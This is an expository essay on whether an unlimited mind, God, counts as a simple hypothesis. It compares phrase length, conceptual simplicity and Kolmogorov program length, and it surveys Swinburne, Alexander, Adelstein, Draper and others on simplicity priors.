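# Is "mind without limits" a simple hypothesis? Short descriptions, long programs and AI forecasts

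## The dispute and the three meanings of "simple"

In the philosophy of religion, a "mind without limits" is a mind, usually God's, with no bound on what it can know, work out or do. Some philosophers hold that such a mind is a simple hypothesis and therefore deserves substantial probability before anyone looks at the evidence. Critics answer that only the phrase is simple. They argue that a description complete enough to run as a program might be enormous, and that nobody has a short one. Both sides accept that simpler hypotheses deserve more initial probability than complicated ones, but they disagree about what to measure when judging simplicity.

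### The exchange of August 2026

In August 2026 several writers on the newsletter platform Substack were arguing about the existence of God. Among them, Matthew Adelstein, a theist who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, debated the philosopher Richard Chappell. Adelstein sorted the contents of the world into minds, physical stuff and abstract objects, and presented theism as the hypothesis that mind exists "totally without limit". He thought this much simpler than the hypothesis of a god with a particular set of desires, powers and pieces of knowledge.

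The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) quoted the passage in *Why I'm Staying Out Of The Substack Religion Debate*, published on 19 August, and called the reasoning a sleight of hand. He argued that a limit is a missing capability, so removing limits adds capabilities, even though it looks like subtraction. Adelstein replied with a piece whose title parodied Alexander's. It described God as "a mind set to infinity" and minds as fundamental, with no non-mental parts that a description would have to list. Alexander then published a second post, which collected readers' comments and long extracts from Adelstein's reply, along with his answers. There he gave the charge its lasting name, "fake simplicity", and restated it in terms of computer files, arguing that nobody can type "mind without limits" into a programming language and get a God who answers questions.

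The meaning of "simple" matters outside theology because people who accept a hypothesis as simple give it a higher probability before they consider the evidence, whether it concerns God, a law of physics or a future machine. In Bayesian reasoning, the standard account of how evidence should change belief, the odds between two hypotheses after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by how much better one of them predicted the evidence. If both predicted it equally well, the starting odds decide which is more probable. Some of Alexander's readers asked whether his argument would also count against superintelligent AI. He thought not, because forecasts of such AI describe minds made of matter with an ordinary history, and do not depend on perfect mind being simple.

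### Letters, concepts and programs

The crudest measure is the length of an English phrase. "Mind without limits" has 19 characters including spaces, which makes 152 bits (zeros or ones) at the usual eight bits, or one byte, per character. Alexander notes that a theist could go lower still, to one byte (the number one, for the maximum of everything) or to none at all (existence with no conditions on it). Being able to shorten the description so easily is a reason to distrust the measure. In *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective*, a survey of the mathematics, Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2008) point out that treating blocks of *k* letters as single letters of a bigger alphabet divides the length of every text by *k*. They count in binary to prevent this. But binary does not stop someone from coining a shorter word for God, and a new word would not change how simple God is. The byte count is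 Alexander's reading of Adelstein, whose own case rests on concepts.

Philosophers more often have conceptual simplicity in mind. A hypothesis is simple in this sense if it brings in few kinds of thing and leaves no arbitrary numbers unexplained. A law of gravity in which the force falls off with the distance to the power 2 is simpler than one with the power 2.00000016, because the second number seems to need an explanation. Alexander reports a saying that only zero, one and infinity need no justification. A mind of unlimited knowledge does very well by this standard, because it is one kind of thing and involves no arbitrary number. The measure has no unit, though, and people apply it differently. A theory that one alien engineered Napoleon's career is simpler than the usual history if we count individual things, since the usual history, as Alexander observes, needs thousands of Frenchmen.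 But the usual history is simpler if we count *kinds* of thing, because everyone already accepts that Frenchmen exist.

Critics such as Alexander measure simplicity by the length of the shortest working program. A description counts only if a computer can run it and produce the thing described, or a full simulation of it. This measure often agrees with conceptual simplicity. For example, the extra digits in 2.00000016 make a hypothesis conceptually less simple and also lengthen the program. The two measures differ for "mind", because one familiar concept may need a very long program, and this is where Adelstein and Alexander disagree.

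### Kolmogorov complexity

Mathematicians turned to programs because asking for the shortest description in ordinary language leads to a contradiction. It is known as Berry's paradox, after the Oxford librarian who suggested it. An example is the first string of zeros and ones, in dictionary order, that no description of fewer than 1,000 bits can single out. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff word this in 106 characters, or 742 bits at seven bits each, so 742 bits single out a string that supposedly needs at least 1,000. In the 1960s the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov avoided this by counting only computer programs as descriptions. Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin arrived at similar ideas independently.

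The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written K(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x*. In symbols, for a computer U,

K(*x*) = min { |*p*| : U(*p*) = *x* },

where |*p*| is the length of the program *p* and U(*p*) is what the computer prints when it runs *p*. The program gets no other input, so anything it needs to know has to be inside it.

Suppose *x* is a million zeros. The Python program `print("0"*10**6)` prints it and is only 16 characters, or 128 bits, long. Now suppose *x* is the record of a million fair coin flips, with 0 for heads and 1 for tails. A program can always contain the entire record and print it, which takes a million bits plus a little for the print instruction. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than that will work, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. There are 2^1,000,000 possible records, but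 fewer than 2^999,980 programs that are at least 21 bits shorter than a million bits. Each program prints at most one record, so fewer than one record in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more.

Both strings have short descriptions in English. "A million zeros" has 15 characters and "a million coin flips" has 20. A listener could write down the exact string from the first phrase, but the second describes only the kind of string and leaves out the million bits that distinguish this one from others. The length of a phrase doesn't show whether it specifies an exact string or only a kind of string.

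Python was a choice, of course. The computer or programming language in which one counts is the reference language, and a different one gives different lengths. What keeps K from being merely a fact about Python is the invariance theorem, which Kolmogorov proved in 1965. It concerns universal languages, meaning those in which one can write any program that any computer can run. For two such languages A and B there is a constant *c* such that

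|K_A(*x*) − K_B(*x*)| ≤ *c* for every string *x*.

The proof uses an interpreter for B, which is a program written in A that carries out instructions written in B. With this interpreter in front of it, any B program can run on an A machine. The interpreter has a fixed length, so it adds the same number of bits whether *x* is a short word or an encyclopedia. In Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff's version, an interpreter of *e* bits adds 2*e* + 1 bits, because the input must also mark where the interpreter ends and the program starts.

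The theorem sets no upper limit on *c*. Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, and he concluded that one could speak of the complexity of *War and Peace* as practically unique. A few hundred bits are negligible for a long novel but exceed the full length of a 152-bit phrase, so the choice of language matters most for very short descriptions like those theists propose.

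Another difficulty is that no algorithm can compute K. Anyone with a working program for *x* knows that K(*x*) is at most the length of that program, and a longer search may turn up a shorter one. But Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff set out Kolmogorov's proof that no computable procedure can supply ever-higher guaranteed minimums for K. Someone with a large file therefore knows a maximum, but has no general way to find out how far below it the true value of K is. This makes it much harder to establish that no short program exists than that nobody has found one.

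### Naming, simulating and building

In his first post, Alexander joked that if removing limits made things simpler, it should be easier to build a starship than a biplane. A reader called Kveldred objected that this confuses the number of bits needed to specify a thing with the work needed to make it. "A sphere" is a simpler idea than "a small sphere", Kveldred wrote, but nobody concludes that a sphere of unlimited size would be easier to construct. Alexander agreed that he had put the point badly and restated it in terms of schematics, meaning descriptions complete enough to build or simulate from. In English, the starship may well be shorter to describe, as an aircraft without limits, while a description of the biplane has to include a top speed, a maximum altitude and a breaking stress. But the biplane has fewer parts and needs less precision, so its blueprint would fit in a smaller file.

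Naming a thing, simulating it and building it are three separate jobs. Naming it means picking it out for someone who already knows what it is or can go and look. Simulating it means supplying a file that behaves as the thing does when a computer runs it. Building it also takes materials, labour and time. Kolmogorov complexity concerns only the length of the file, not the cost of the hardware or the running time, so a 100-bit program still counts as 100 bits even if it needs longer than the age of the universe to finish.

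On this understanding, Kveldred's sphere does not count against the program measure. Alexander grants that a graphics file for a sphere of no particular size could be shorter than one for a sphere of a stated size, because it leaves out a number. So the version without a limit sometimes has the shorter program. Whether that holds for minds depends on what the file for a mind would have to contain.

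Before any counting, someone has to choose a string to represent the mind, because K applies only to strings. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff stress that all such modelling keeps a few features of the real thing and discards the rest. Alexander keeps what the mind can do, so the right file is one that solves the problems and answers the questions that the mind would. A philosopher who thinks that conscious experience is the essence of a mind could object that this discards the main thing. Still, the disputed claim, that a mind without limits would know everything and be able to design a universe, is about what a mind can do.

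### From length to probability

A simplicity prior turns lengths into starting probabilities. In its standard form, a hypothesis that takes a program of L bits gets the weight 2^(−L), so every extra bit halves the weight. If one hypothesis is ten bits longer than another, the evidence must favour it by a factor of 1,024 to make the two equally probable. One reason to use this formula is that 2^(−L) is the chance that L flips of a fair coin would spell out the program. The weights can serve as probabilities only if they add up to no more than one, which Kraft's inequality guarantees as long as no program in the language is the beginning of another.

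Solomonoff induction is a method of prediction based on this prior. It represents everything observed so far as a string of bits and gives the weight 2^(−L) to every program whose output begins with that string. To predict the next bit, it compares the total weight of the programs that continue with a 0 with the total weight of those that continue with a 1. As more data come in, programs that get a bit wrong are excluded, and the rest share the probability in proportion to their original weights. Nobody can carry this out exactly, because there is no general method for determining whether a program will ever produce the required output. People who use it treat it as an ideal that practical reasoning should approximate.

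Under such a prior, a hypothesis's weight depends enormously on whether we measure the phrase or the program. Alexander suggests that the nearest thing to a schematic of a highly capable mind is the file of learned numbers, or weights, that makes up an AI model. He puts the file for OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 10 terabytes, or 8×10^13 bits. The figure is his, not OpenAI's, but an error of a factor of ten either way would hardly matter here. The phrase "mind without limits" takes 152 bits. A 152-bit hypothesis gets a prior weight of about one in 6×10^45, while a hypothesis of 8×10^13 bits gets one in a number with some 24 trillion digits. To make up the difference, the longer hypothesis would need around 80 trillion independent observations, each twice as probable under it as under the shorter one.

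Even the 152-bit count gives a tiny probability, so counting letters alone doesn't give God a substantial prior. But the short count would make the God hypothesis far more probable than any rival that had to specify its minds in full.

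## The case that a mind without limits is simple

Adelstein, like the philosophers who argued along these lines before him, holds that a limit is an extra claim about a thing, so a hypothesis that leaves the limit out claims less and deserves more probability before the evidence is considered. None of them rests the case on "mind without limits" being only 19 characters long. The argument matters most when the rival hypothesis is a god with enormous but finite power. Such a god could have made the universe just as well as an all-powerful one, so the evidence barely separates the two and the theist needs the starting odds to do it.

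### Zero, infinity and the numbers between

Richard Swinburne, a philosopher of religion at Oxford, gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Existence of God*. He holds that a hypothesis is simpler if it gives an object an infinite amount of some property rather than a large finite amount. Ted Poston's *The intrinsic probability of grand explanatory theories* (2020) quotes a passage in which Swinburne compares God with a particle. Swinburne says it is simpler to suppose that a particle has zero mass than a mass of 0.34127 units, and that it moves infinitely fast than at 301,000 kilometres per second. He argues that an all-powerful God is likewise a simpler hypothesis than a god who can rearrange matter but cannot create it. He wrote that "a finite limitation cries out for an explanation" of why it falls just there, while the absence of a limit does not.

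The philosopher Jeremy Gwiazda collected Swinburne's reasons for this principle and thought them insufficient. Calum Miller (2015), in *Is theism a simple hypothesis?*, reviews the exchange and sides with Swinburne, though mostly for reasons of his own.

One of Swinburne's reasons is that we can understand infinity without understanding any particular huge number. Gwiazda replies that a person can also understand a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros, without any idea of infinity. Miller concedes the point. Swinburne answers by describing God's power as having zero limit. Anyone who understands a positive number already understands zero, so zero limit should be simpler than any particular limit.

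That answer makes simplicity depend on what we decide to measure. Unlimited power is infinity on a scale of power but zero on a scale of lack of power. Miller compares this to Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about probability. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one centimetre. If all side lengths are equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than half a centimetre. If all face areas are equally likely, only a quarter do, because a side of half a centimetre gives a face of a quarter of a square centimetre. To get one answer, we have to say which scale is natural, and Miller thinks power is more natural to measure than its absence.

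Swinburne also appeals to the history of science. Medieval thinkers thought light travelled instantly and Newton thought gravity acted instantly, at a time when the evidence could not distinguish an infinite speed from a very high one. Gwiazda points out that Empedocles, Francis Bacon and Galileo all thought the speed of light was finite, and that those who thought it infinite may have been unwilling to contradict Aristotle. He adds that an infinity in physics is often a sign of error. When a theory gives an infinite density for the centre of a black hole, physicists usually suspect that the theory fails there. Swinburne himself says that infinite density is physically impossible.

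Miller gives other examples. Physicists put no limit on the range of gravity or electromagnetism, and before the twentieth century almost all scientists thought the universe was infinitely old. The chemist Walther Nernst told Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker that denying infinite time would betray the foundations of science. Light, gravity and the age of the universe all turned out to be finite cases, as far as anyone can now tell. Miller replies that this doesn't matter, since the question is what it was reasonable to expect before the evidence came in. That is a fair point, but a preference for the infinite that has this record is a poor reason to put very high odds on the infinite hypothesis.

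Swinburne's mathematical examples are more convincing. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on for ever is exactly 2. If we stop after ten terms, the sum is 1.998046875, and the formula has to include the number of terms. As with the sphere of no stated size, removing the limit shortens the description. His argument requires the same to be true of power and knowledge.

### One property or several?

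Swinburne's general test of simplicity favours hypotheses that posit few things, few kinds of thing and few properties. The God of traditional theism seems to have many properties, being all-powerful, all-knowing, perfectly free, perfectly good, bodiless and eternal. In *The Christian God*, Swinburne tries to derive them all from a single property, which he calls "pure, limitless, intentional power".

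Poston argues that a being with unlimited intentional power can do whatever it intends, so it is all-powerful. It has the answer to any question it asks itself, so it knows everything. Its power is also pure, meaning that it acts only on reasons and not from urges or outside pressure. If seeing that something is good is enough to motivate a being with no competing urges, it will also be perfectly good. This last step depends on the disputed view in ethics that moral beliefs motivate by themselves.

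Bruce Langtry (2011), in *Swinburne on the Simplicity of Theism*, doubts that anyone can count properties in the way this requires. Being a bachelor might be two properties (unmarried and a man) or four (unmarried, adult, male and human). It is also unclear whether the count for a hypothesis should include every property involved in what follows from it. If it should, the count for theism becomes absurdly large. An all-powerful God could prevent there being any tennis players or unicorns, so the count would have to include the properties of being a tennis player and being a unicorn. Swinburne told Langtry that he rejects this rule. But without it, the count for "this tablet contains aspirin" includes being aspirin but not being an acid or a painkiller, so the count depends on how the hypothesis is worded.

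Langtry then grants, for the sake of argument, that the long list of divine properties and the single property are logically equivalent. Swinburne concludes from this equivalence that the list must be as simple as the single property. Langtry asks why we shouldn't instead conclude that the single property is more complicated than it sounds. Swinburne relies largely on the intuition that limitless power is simple, which is not strong enough to settle the question. Langtry concludes only that Swinburne has not shown theism to be simple, not that theism is complex.

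### Counting bits for the fundamental things

Adelstein avoids some of this trouble by counting bits instead of properties. On his account, a theory is as simple as the shortest description of what it treats as fundamental, meaning what exists without any deeper explanation. Including whatever follows from the fundamental things doesn't make the description longer. The description is written in an ideal language in which only fundamental things have their own words. English has a short word for refrigerators, but the ideal language would have to spell out a refrigerator's parts. Adelstein believes that mind is fundamental, which is disputed. If he is right, "mind" is one word in the ideal language, and "without limit" adds little. He thinks several other short descriptions would also work, such as a being of unlimited goodness or an unlimited agent.

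His reply to Alexander in August 2026 defended the "without limit" part with comparisons from outside theology. One compared the theory that the universe is infinite with the theory that it is exactly 10 quintillion (10^19) metres across. The infinite universe contains more, but nobody would call that theory more complicated for that reason, since the finite theory has to specify a number. Specifying one whole number of metres out of all those up to 10^19 takes about 63 bits. If each bit halves the prior, a theory with a typical exact width starts out about 10^19 times less probable than one that specifies no width.

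Adelstein makes the same point about laws of nature. A theory on which the laws hold everywhere is better than one on which they fail in some random patch of space. His most extreme example is modal realism, the view that every possible world exists. It is simpler than the view that every possible world exists except one, even though it includes one more world. Alexander accepted this last example, which counts against his original complaint about removing limits because it shows that adding things sometimes makes a hypothesis simpler.

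But it doesn't always, and Adelstein needs to say when. He gives two conditions under which a limit costs extra, and credits them to a post by the philosopher Dustin Crummett:

- The simplest description of the limited thing starts with the unlimited thing and then adds the limit. For example, the easiest way to describe a being that knows every fact but one is to say that it knows every fact and then name the exception.
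- The limit is arbitrary. If God is ignorant of one fact, we can ask why it is that fact and not another.

The theory with the lawless patch meets both conditions. A biplane doesn't meet the first, because a description of a biplane starts with wings and an engine. Nobody would start with an aircraft that can do everything and then add limits. This helps to explain why the argument seems much more convincing for worlds and laws than for machines.

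It also suggests which minds the argument applies to. The first condition counts heavily against a god who knows everything except the contents of one drawer. It counts much less against a mouse, since the shortest description of what a mouse knows surely doesn't start with omniscience. A theist can still use the second condition to ask why the mouse knows these things and not others, but the mouse's senses and history explain that. Only a limited mind that nothing made would lack such an explanation.

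Adelstein thinks that even people who are unconvinced should allow at least a 1% chance that one of his accounts of God's simplicity succeeds, and that if one does, God's prior probability is at least 1%. Multiplying these gives a prior of at least 1 in 10,000. Evidence could overcome a prior that low fairly easily, since it amounts to between 13 and 14 halvings, compared with the 152 that come from counting the letters of the phrase.

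Alexander objects that the same reasoning would support magical gremlins. Physicists have not reconciled quantum mechanics with general relativity, and the true theory may be complicated. A theory in which gremlins smooth over the differences would be very simple if we declared the gremlins to be perfectly simple entities that need no explanation. He compares Adelstein's move to Pascal's Wager, in which a small chance of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else, and admits that he has no good answer to such arguments. This one does have an arithmetical limit, because no more than 10,000 incompatible hypotheses can each have a prior of 1 in 10,000, and people can invent more simple-sounding creators than that. So we can't give every such hypothesis a 1% chance of being simple.

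### Laws without exceptions

Miller had already turned the comparison with uniform laws into an argument about probabilities. He considers the law that all protons have a charge of +1, and the rival hypothesis that all protons except one do. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 protons, so physicists examining any ordinary sample would almost certainly miss the exception. Their observations therefore fit both hypotheses about equally well. Yet physicists believe the law, so Miller infers that they must have considered it far more probable to begin with.

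The number of rivals shows how much more probable the law must be, because any of the 10^80 protons could be the exception. Someone who thinks the law more probable than all those rivals together must give each of them, on average, less than 10^−80 of the law's prior. Miller applies this reasoning to a god who can do everything except scratch his left ear, a god who can do everything except scratch his nose, and so on without end. He argues that if the huge number of possible exceptions does not make us doubt the law, the huge number of possible limitations should not make us prefer a slightly limited god.

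This is a good argument against gods with odd gaps in their powers. One weakness is that physicists have long observed that particles of the same kind are alike, and have theories that explain why. Their confidence in the law may come largely from that experience, which someone comparing gods before looking at any evidence lacks.

A more serious problem is that a rule without exceptions can still contain a limit. Miller's law has no exceptions, but the charge in it is a particular finite value. "God can rearrange any matter and create none" has no exceptions either, and it describes the limited god whom Swinburne wanted to exclude. Miller has to allow some such rules himself, because Swinburne's God cannot do evil. He says that "God can carry out all his intentions" is still a simple rule, even if God's intentions cover only some of what is possible, because God's freedom and knowledge explain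 why he never intends evil. In his view, a restriction counts heavily against a hypothesis only when the available explanations for it are contrived. The case then depends on the other half of Swinburne's argument, the claim that limits need explaining.

### Do limits need a special explanation?

Joshua Rasmussen, in *The Argument from Arbitrary Limits for God Defended*, builds a whole argument on this claim:

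1. A fundamental reality does not depend on a prior explanation. This is true by definition.
2. Any limit depends on a prior explanation.
3. So a fundamental reality has no fundamental limits.
4. Anything imperfect has some fundamental limit, such as a limit in power.
5. So a fundamental reality is perfect.

The argument leaves open whether there is a fundamental reality. It depends almost entirely on the claim that limits need explanations. Rasmussen defines a limit as a property that could come in a greater amount. If a building is 1,000 metres tall, it could have been taller, and we expect there to be some reason why it isn't. He thinks the same is true of the power of whatever is fundamental. He also offers a more cautious version, in which limits give us *some* reason to expect an explanation, but other considerations may outweigh that reason.

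The atheist writer Sebastian Montesinos suggested that it is more economical to give the first cause just enough power to produce the universe. Rasmussen replies that we could only learn how much is "just enough" by looking at the universe, and what we learn from looking can't raise a hypothesis's probability before we look. He is right about priors, but this doesn't show that maximal power deserves special treatment. As one reader commented under his essay, maximal power is also a specific amount. Like any specific amount, it excludes all the others.

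Under Rasmussen's definition, the maximum doesn't count as a limit because nothing greater is possible, but we can still ask why reality has the greatest possible power rather than less. M. C. Bradley had already made the same objection to Swinburne, and Philip Goff, a philosopher who believes in a limited God, has made it too. *A Response to Philip Goff's 'Limited God Hypothesis'* (Woolfe, 2024) reports Goff's view that unlimited attributes would be just as mysterious as limited ones.

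The reader also questioned where the principle comes from. In our experience limited things have explanations, but so do coloured things and things with minds. Someone who generalised from things with minds would conclude that a fundamental reality has no mind. Rasmussen would need a reason to generalise from limits in particular, and his main one seems to be that the size of a limit never affects whether it needs explaining.

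Even if the principle is true, it doesn't obviously imply that God exists. Montesinos suggests that the initial state might have no boundaries in space or time and no moral properties. Part of Rasmussen's reply is that maximal causal power would include the power to produce thoughts, so a reality without limits would be a mind. But the early universe also had that power, in the sense that it eventually produced thinkers, and that is little reason to call it a mind.

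Poston accepts that brute limits are a fault in a theory but gives up the claim that theism is simple. He thinks Swinburne's idea of simplicity works against theism in one respect, because Swinburne counts readily observable properties as simpler and nobody can observe God. Poston's objection to brute limits rests on how explanation usually works. No human being is 100 feet tall, because a heart strong enough to pump blood that high would damage other organs. When physicists find that the gravitational constant has a particular value, they look for something deeper that fixes it. A theory of everything has nothing deeper to appeal to, so it should not contain any such values.

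By this standard Poston finds three serious candidates: theism, a form of atheism on which every contingent possibility is real in some world or other, and axiarchism, the view that the universe exists because it is good that it should. Each gets a prior of about a third, and Poston says that a tenth would be enough if there turned out to be ten candidates. His version therefore gives theism a respectable prior, but it gives the same prior to an unlimited reality with no mind behind it, because the absence of limits favours an unlimited mind only over limited minds.

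### The lottery

Paul Draper, another philosopher of religion, grants that an unlimited God may be more plausible than any one specific limited alternative, but doubts that it is more plausible than all of them combined. A reader of Rasmussen's essay illustrates the objection with a lottery. Suppose one ticket has a 30% chance of winning and 70 others have a 1% chance each. The first ticket is thirty times as likely to win as any other, but it still has a 70% chance of losing. Mark Wynn raised a similar objection to Swinburne in 1993, arguing that there is only one way to know everything but endlessly many ways to fall short.

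Swinburne thinks the existence of God can be probable given the evidence even if its prior probability is low. When Gwiazda challenged him to give a set of probabilities that would support this conclusion, he did so in *Gwiazda on the Bayesian argument for God* (2011). He gives God a prior of 0.01 and the rival explanations of our world priors of 0.0005, 0.00001 and a "very small number". He gives another 0.005 to some different, godless world, and nearly all the rest, about 98% of the total, to there being nothing at all. He supposes that God would make a world like ours with probability one half, while each rival would certainly produce it. On these figures, the probability of God given the evidence is about 0.005/0.0055, or 91%.

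The figures are consistent, which is all Gwiazda asked for. But the rivals are supposed to exhaust the alternatives, so the priors of all the limited gods who could have made our world must add up to about 0.0005. Draper would dispute this. If each limited god had a prior of 0.00001, the combined prior of 500 of them would equal that of the unlimited god. Swinburne can resist this objection only if the prior of each limited god falls as we think of more of them.

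Poston needs the same thing for his argument. He says that if we spread probability evenly over all the limitations a finite spirit might have, each particular set of limitations gets a probability of zero, so no such spirit is a serious candidate. The first part may be true, but the second doesn't follow. If we choose a point at random on a ruler, every exact point has probability zero, yet we are certain to choose one.

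A prior based on description length gives a more definite answer. Suppose that, once we have described a mind, it takes *s* more bits to say that it has no limit, or *c* more bits to say that it has one, plus further bits to specify the limit. Kraft's inequality also applies to the list of possible limits, so all the limited minds together get a weight of at most 2^(−c), however many there are. The unlimited mind gets 2^(−s). If *c* is 10 and *s* is 2, the unlimited mind outweighs all the limited minds together by at least 256 to 1. If *c* is 1 and *s* is 3, the limited minds can together outweigh the unlimited one by up to 4 to 1.

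So the comparison depends on how much complexity having any limit at all adds, rather than on the number of rivals or the complexity of each particular limit. In Adelstein's example, each exact width up to 10^19 metres starts about 10^19 times less probable than an infinite universe, but there are 10^19 such widths, so together they are about as probable as the infinite universe. A limit adds a lot of complexity for Miller's protons, because it requires adding an exception to the law about protons. It adds little for the mass of Swinburne's particle, because every particle has some mass, so the description has to give a value anyway, and zero is one value among many. If power and knowledge are like the mass of a particle, Draper's objection succeeds, even if the unlimited mind is simpler than each of its rivals.

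## The case that the phrase hides a long program

In his objection, Draper grants that an unlimited mind may be simpler than any particular limited one. Alexander doesn't grant this, because he thinks theists have picked the most complex being imaginable and found a short way of referring to it.

Alexander also objects more broadly to explanations that appeal to a powerful hidden being. The theory that aliens arranged Napoleon's career explains every surprising victory, because sufficiently powerful aliens who wanted him to win would have made sure he did. It also explains his final defeat, since the aliens may have wanted him to have only brief glory. Such a theory can fit anything, so Alexander thinks we have to penalize it before we consider how well it fits. Some theists accept this penalty for conspiracies, which have many moving parts, but claim that God is exempt because he has none,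 an exemption that depends on God being simple.

### Removing a limit adds a capability

Alexander's argument against the exemption has four steps:

1. If a mind has a limit, there is something it can't do.
2. Removing the limit therefore gives the mind a capability that it lacked.
3. A mind with more capabilities usually takes more to specify.
4. So removing every limit leads to the mind that takes the most to specify, although each removal sounds like a subtraction.

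The first two steps are hard to dispute, and even Kveldred, who objected to the aircraft example, could not refute them. Alexander argues that the theist's reasoning is flawed by applying it to other things. If it were sound, factories would receive unlimited aircraft and spend thousands of hours adding constraints to produce a few biplanes. His two-year-old children would be greater artists than Michelangelo, because they limit the beauty of their drawings in many more ways. The more capable of any two things would always count as the simpler, so Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer simpler hypotheses, would favour the most powerful being anyone could think of.

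Adelstein's first condition explains why the trick fails for aircraft, since nobody describes a biplane by starting with an unlimited one. Alexander replies that a convenient word can make almost anything look like the natural starting point. Because "the Taj Mahal" is a short name, describing a lesser building as "like the Taj Mahal, but smaller and with fewer minarets" makes the lesser building sound more complicated. But that description works only for a listener who already knows the Taj Mahal. Anyone else would need a list of where every brick and window goes, and the list would be shorter for the smaller building. Alexander thinks "mind" is the same kind of word, which people coined after meeting many elaborate things that think.

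His other example is addition, which an unlimited mind must be able to do. Calculators, people and AI language models add in different ways, but all of them use some algorithm, and no algorithm is zero bytes long. The file for a mind also has no entry for its limits that someone could delete. Alexander says that the limit of GPT-5 is just the point at which OpenAI stopped building it. By then the model could add numbers but couldn't cure cancer, and deleting a line from its file would not have given it that ability.

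The addition example rules out a zero-byte description of an unlimited mind, but it doesn't show that the description is long, because a program for addition is very short.

### What the sphere shows

Kveldred objected to the starship joke on the grounds that the work needed to build a thing can at best hint at how simple it is. A solid stone pyramid takes thousands of workers to build, even though one sentence is enough to specify it. Alexander fully answers this objection by judging simplicity by the length of the schematic instead of the ease of construction.

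Kveldred wondered in passing whether a sphere of "unlimited" size just meant one of unspecified size, but the two are quite different. A graphics file that omits a sphere's size is shorter because it leaves the size open, but it doesn't describe an infinitely large sphere. If "mind without limits" were short for the same reason, it would describe a mind of unspecified ability, and a mouse's mind would fit that description. Theists mean a mind with the greatest possible ability, so they can't save bits by leaving the ability out.

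But Alexander's concessions about the sphere and modal realism weaken his own argument too, because they mean he can't infer a long file from "no limits" by logic alone. He needs a separate reason to think that very capable minds have long files. Part of his reason is the size of the files for simulated worms and AI models. The rest is a general assumption about capability, which he put in a footnote.

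### Do more capable things need longer programs?

In the footnote, Alexander admits he passes over the difference between "complex" and "capable". He thinks this is safe for anything with a purpose, whether from a designer or from evolution. Designers try to be efficient, so they have no reason to add complexity that does nothing, and the more complex aircraft or animal should usually be the more capable one. He concedes that nobody designed God and that our intuitions may be useless there, but he would still find it a strange coincidence if the most capable being were also the simplest.

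There are exceptions even among things that people design. A program that adds numbers column by column with a carry, as children learn at school, takes a few hundred characters and works on numbers of any length. The natural way to write a program that adds only numbers below 100 is to take the same instructions and insert a check that rejects anything larger, which makes the less capable program longer. A table of all 10,000 sums would be longer still. So Alexander's own example fits Adelstein's pattern, in which the simplest description of the limited thing starts with the unlimited thing.

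Chess is a more extreme case. A program could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game. It would need little more than the rules and would fit on a few pages, but no computer could finish running it. The chess programs people use play imperfectly and are much longer, because their programmers had to find shortcuts.

This suggests why Alexander's assumption works as well as it does for aircraft and animals. Engineers and natural selection have to economise on time, energy and materials, and much of the schematic is devoted to ways of saving them. Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length, not its running time. A being that never had to economise might therefore have a shorter description than one that did, which would support the theist's case. However, chess has exact rules and a definite goal, and nobody has written a comparable program for everything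 an unlimited mind is supposed to do. The nearest candidate is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's short formula for an ideal agent, which no computer can run.

*Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*, another post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, also starts from a case in which a short description yields a great deal. The case is cellular automata, sets of simple rules that create complex behaviour, and the post treats the universe as another example. In his reply to Adelstein, Alexander imagines a program that goes through all the one-character programs in some language, then all the two-character ones, and so on for ever. He worried that this might be mathematically impossible, but it can be done if the programs take turns. The computer runs the first program for one step, then the first two for a step each, then the first three, and so on, so a program that never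 finishes can't hold up the others. The instructions for doing this are short, and they eventually run every mind that a computer could simulate.

But they don't give us a short description of God. The computer runs the stupid minds as well as the clever ones, and to get an answer from a particular mind we would have to specify its program, which in general takes about as many bits as the program itself. A theist therefore needs a short program for an unlimited mind in particular, and short programs for other impressive things aren't enough. Alexander can't prove that no such program exists, because there is no general method for proving such things.

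### Thor and Maxwell's equations

The idea that a familiar word can stand for a long program was already well known among Alexander's readers. *Occam's Razor*, by the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2007), starts with the novelist Robert Heinlein's remark that the simplest explanation of anything is that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. Replacing that whole sentence with a made-up word such as "Fnord" would save nothing, because we would first have to tell the listener what "Fnord" stood for. "Witch" is also an abbreviation, and it seems simple only because everyone has already learned it.

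Yudkowsky then compares two explanations of lightning. The Norse said that a powerful agent, Thor, was angry, while physicists use Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism. Thor is much quicker to explain to people, because they know how anger feels but have to learn calculus. But a program that simulates the equations is far easier to write than one that simulates an emotional mind, because anger depends on neural circuitry that people use without seeing it. Kveldred might point out that a program that is easier to write isn't always shorter, but in this case it surely is.

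Some of the essay's readers thought this unfair to the Norse, who already knew about human beings. Any model they had of the world must have included angry agents, so one more should have added little complexity. One reader added that the Norse would have done badly by switching to counting bits on an abstract computer, because their own language reflected what was common around them. On this view, Thor was a bad explanation because it failed when people investigated it.

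The readers are right about ordinary agents. Someone who finds footprints in the snow can suspect a neighbour without counting the full complexity of a human brain against that hypothesis. But this helps the case for a thunder god more than the case for a creator. If God comes first and the laws of physics follow from God's decisions, we can't describe God's mind by referring to human minds, which appear billions of years later. We could instead state the laws of physics, let people evolve, and then add "a mind like theirs, but unlimited". That might make God shorter to describe, but the description would already include the laws, and God would be an extra assumption.

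Another reader noticed how much depends on the word "emotional". If intelligence has a simple mathematical description, an intelligent god could be quite probable before we look at the evidence, perhaps more probable than physics with its long list of particles. Others answered that intelligence alone wouldn't be enough, because the description must also specify a god who wants lightning to behave as Maxwell's equations predict. Adelstein tries to answer this by deriving God's goodness from the absence of limits, so that God's aims add no bits to the description. Even if that works, we would still have to derive the laws of electromagnetism from God's goodness.

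Yudkowsky has a second objection to the witch explanation. Suppose we want to tell a friend that we saw the sequence 0101010101. If we say that a witch produced it, we still have to spell out the sequence, so mentioning the witch just makes the message longer. A hypothesis can make up for its own length only by making the evidence more probable.

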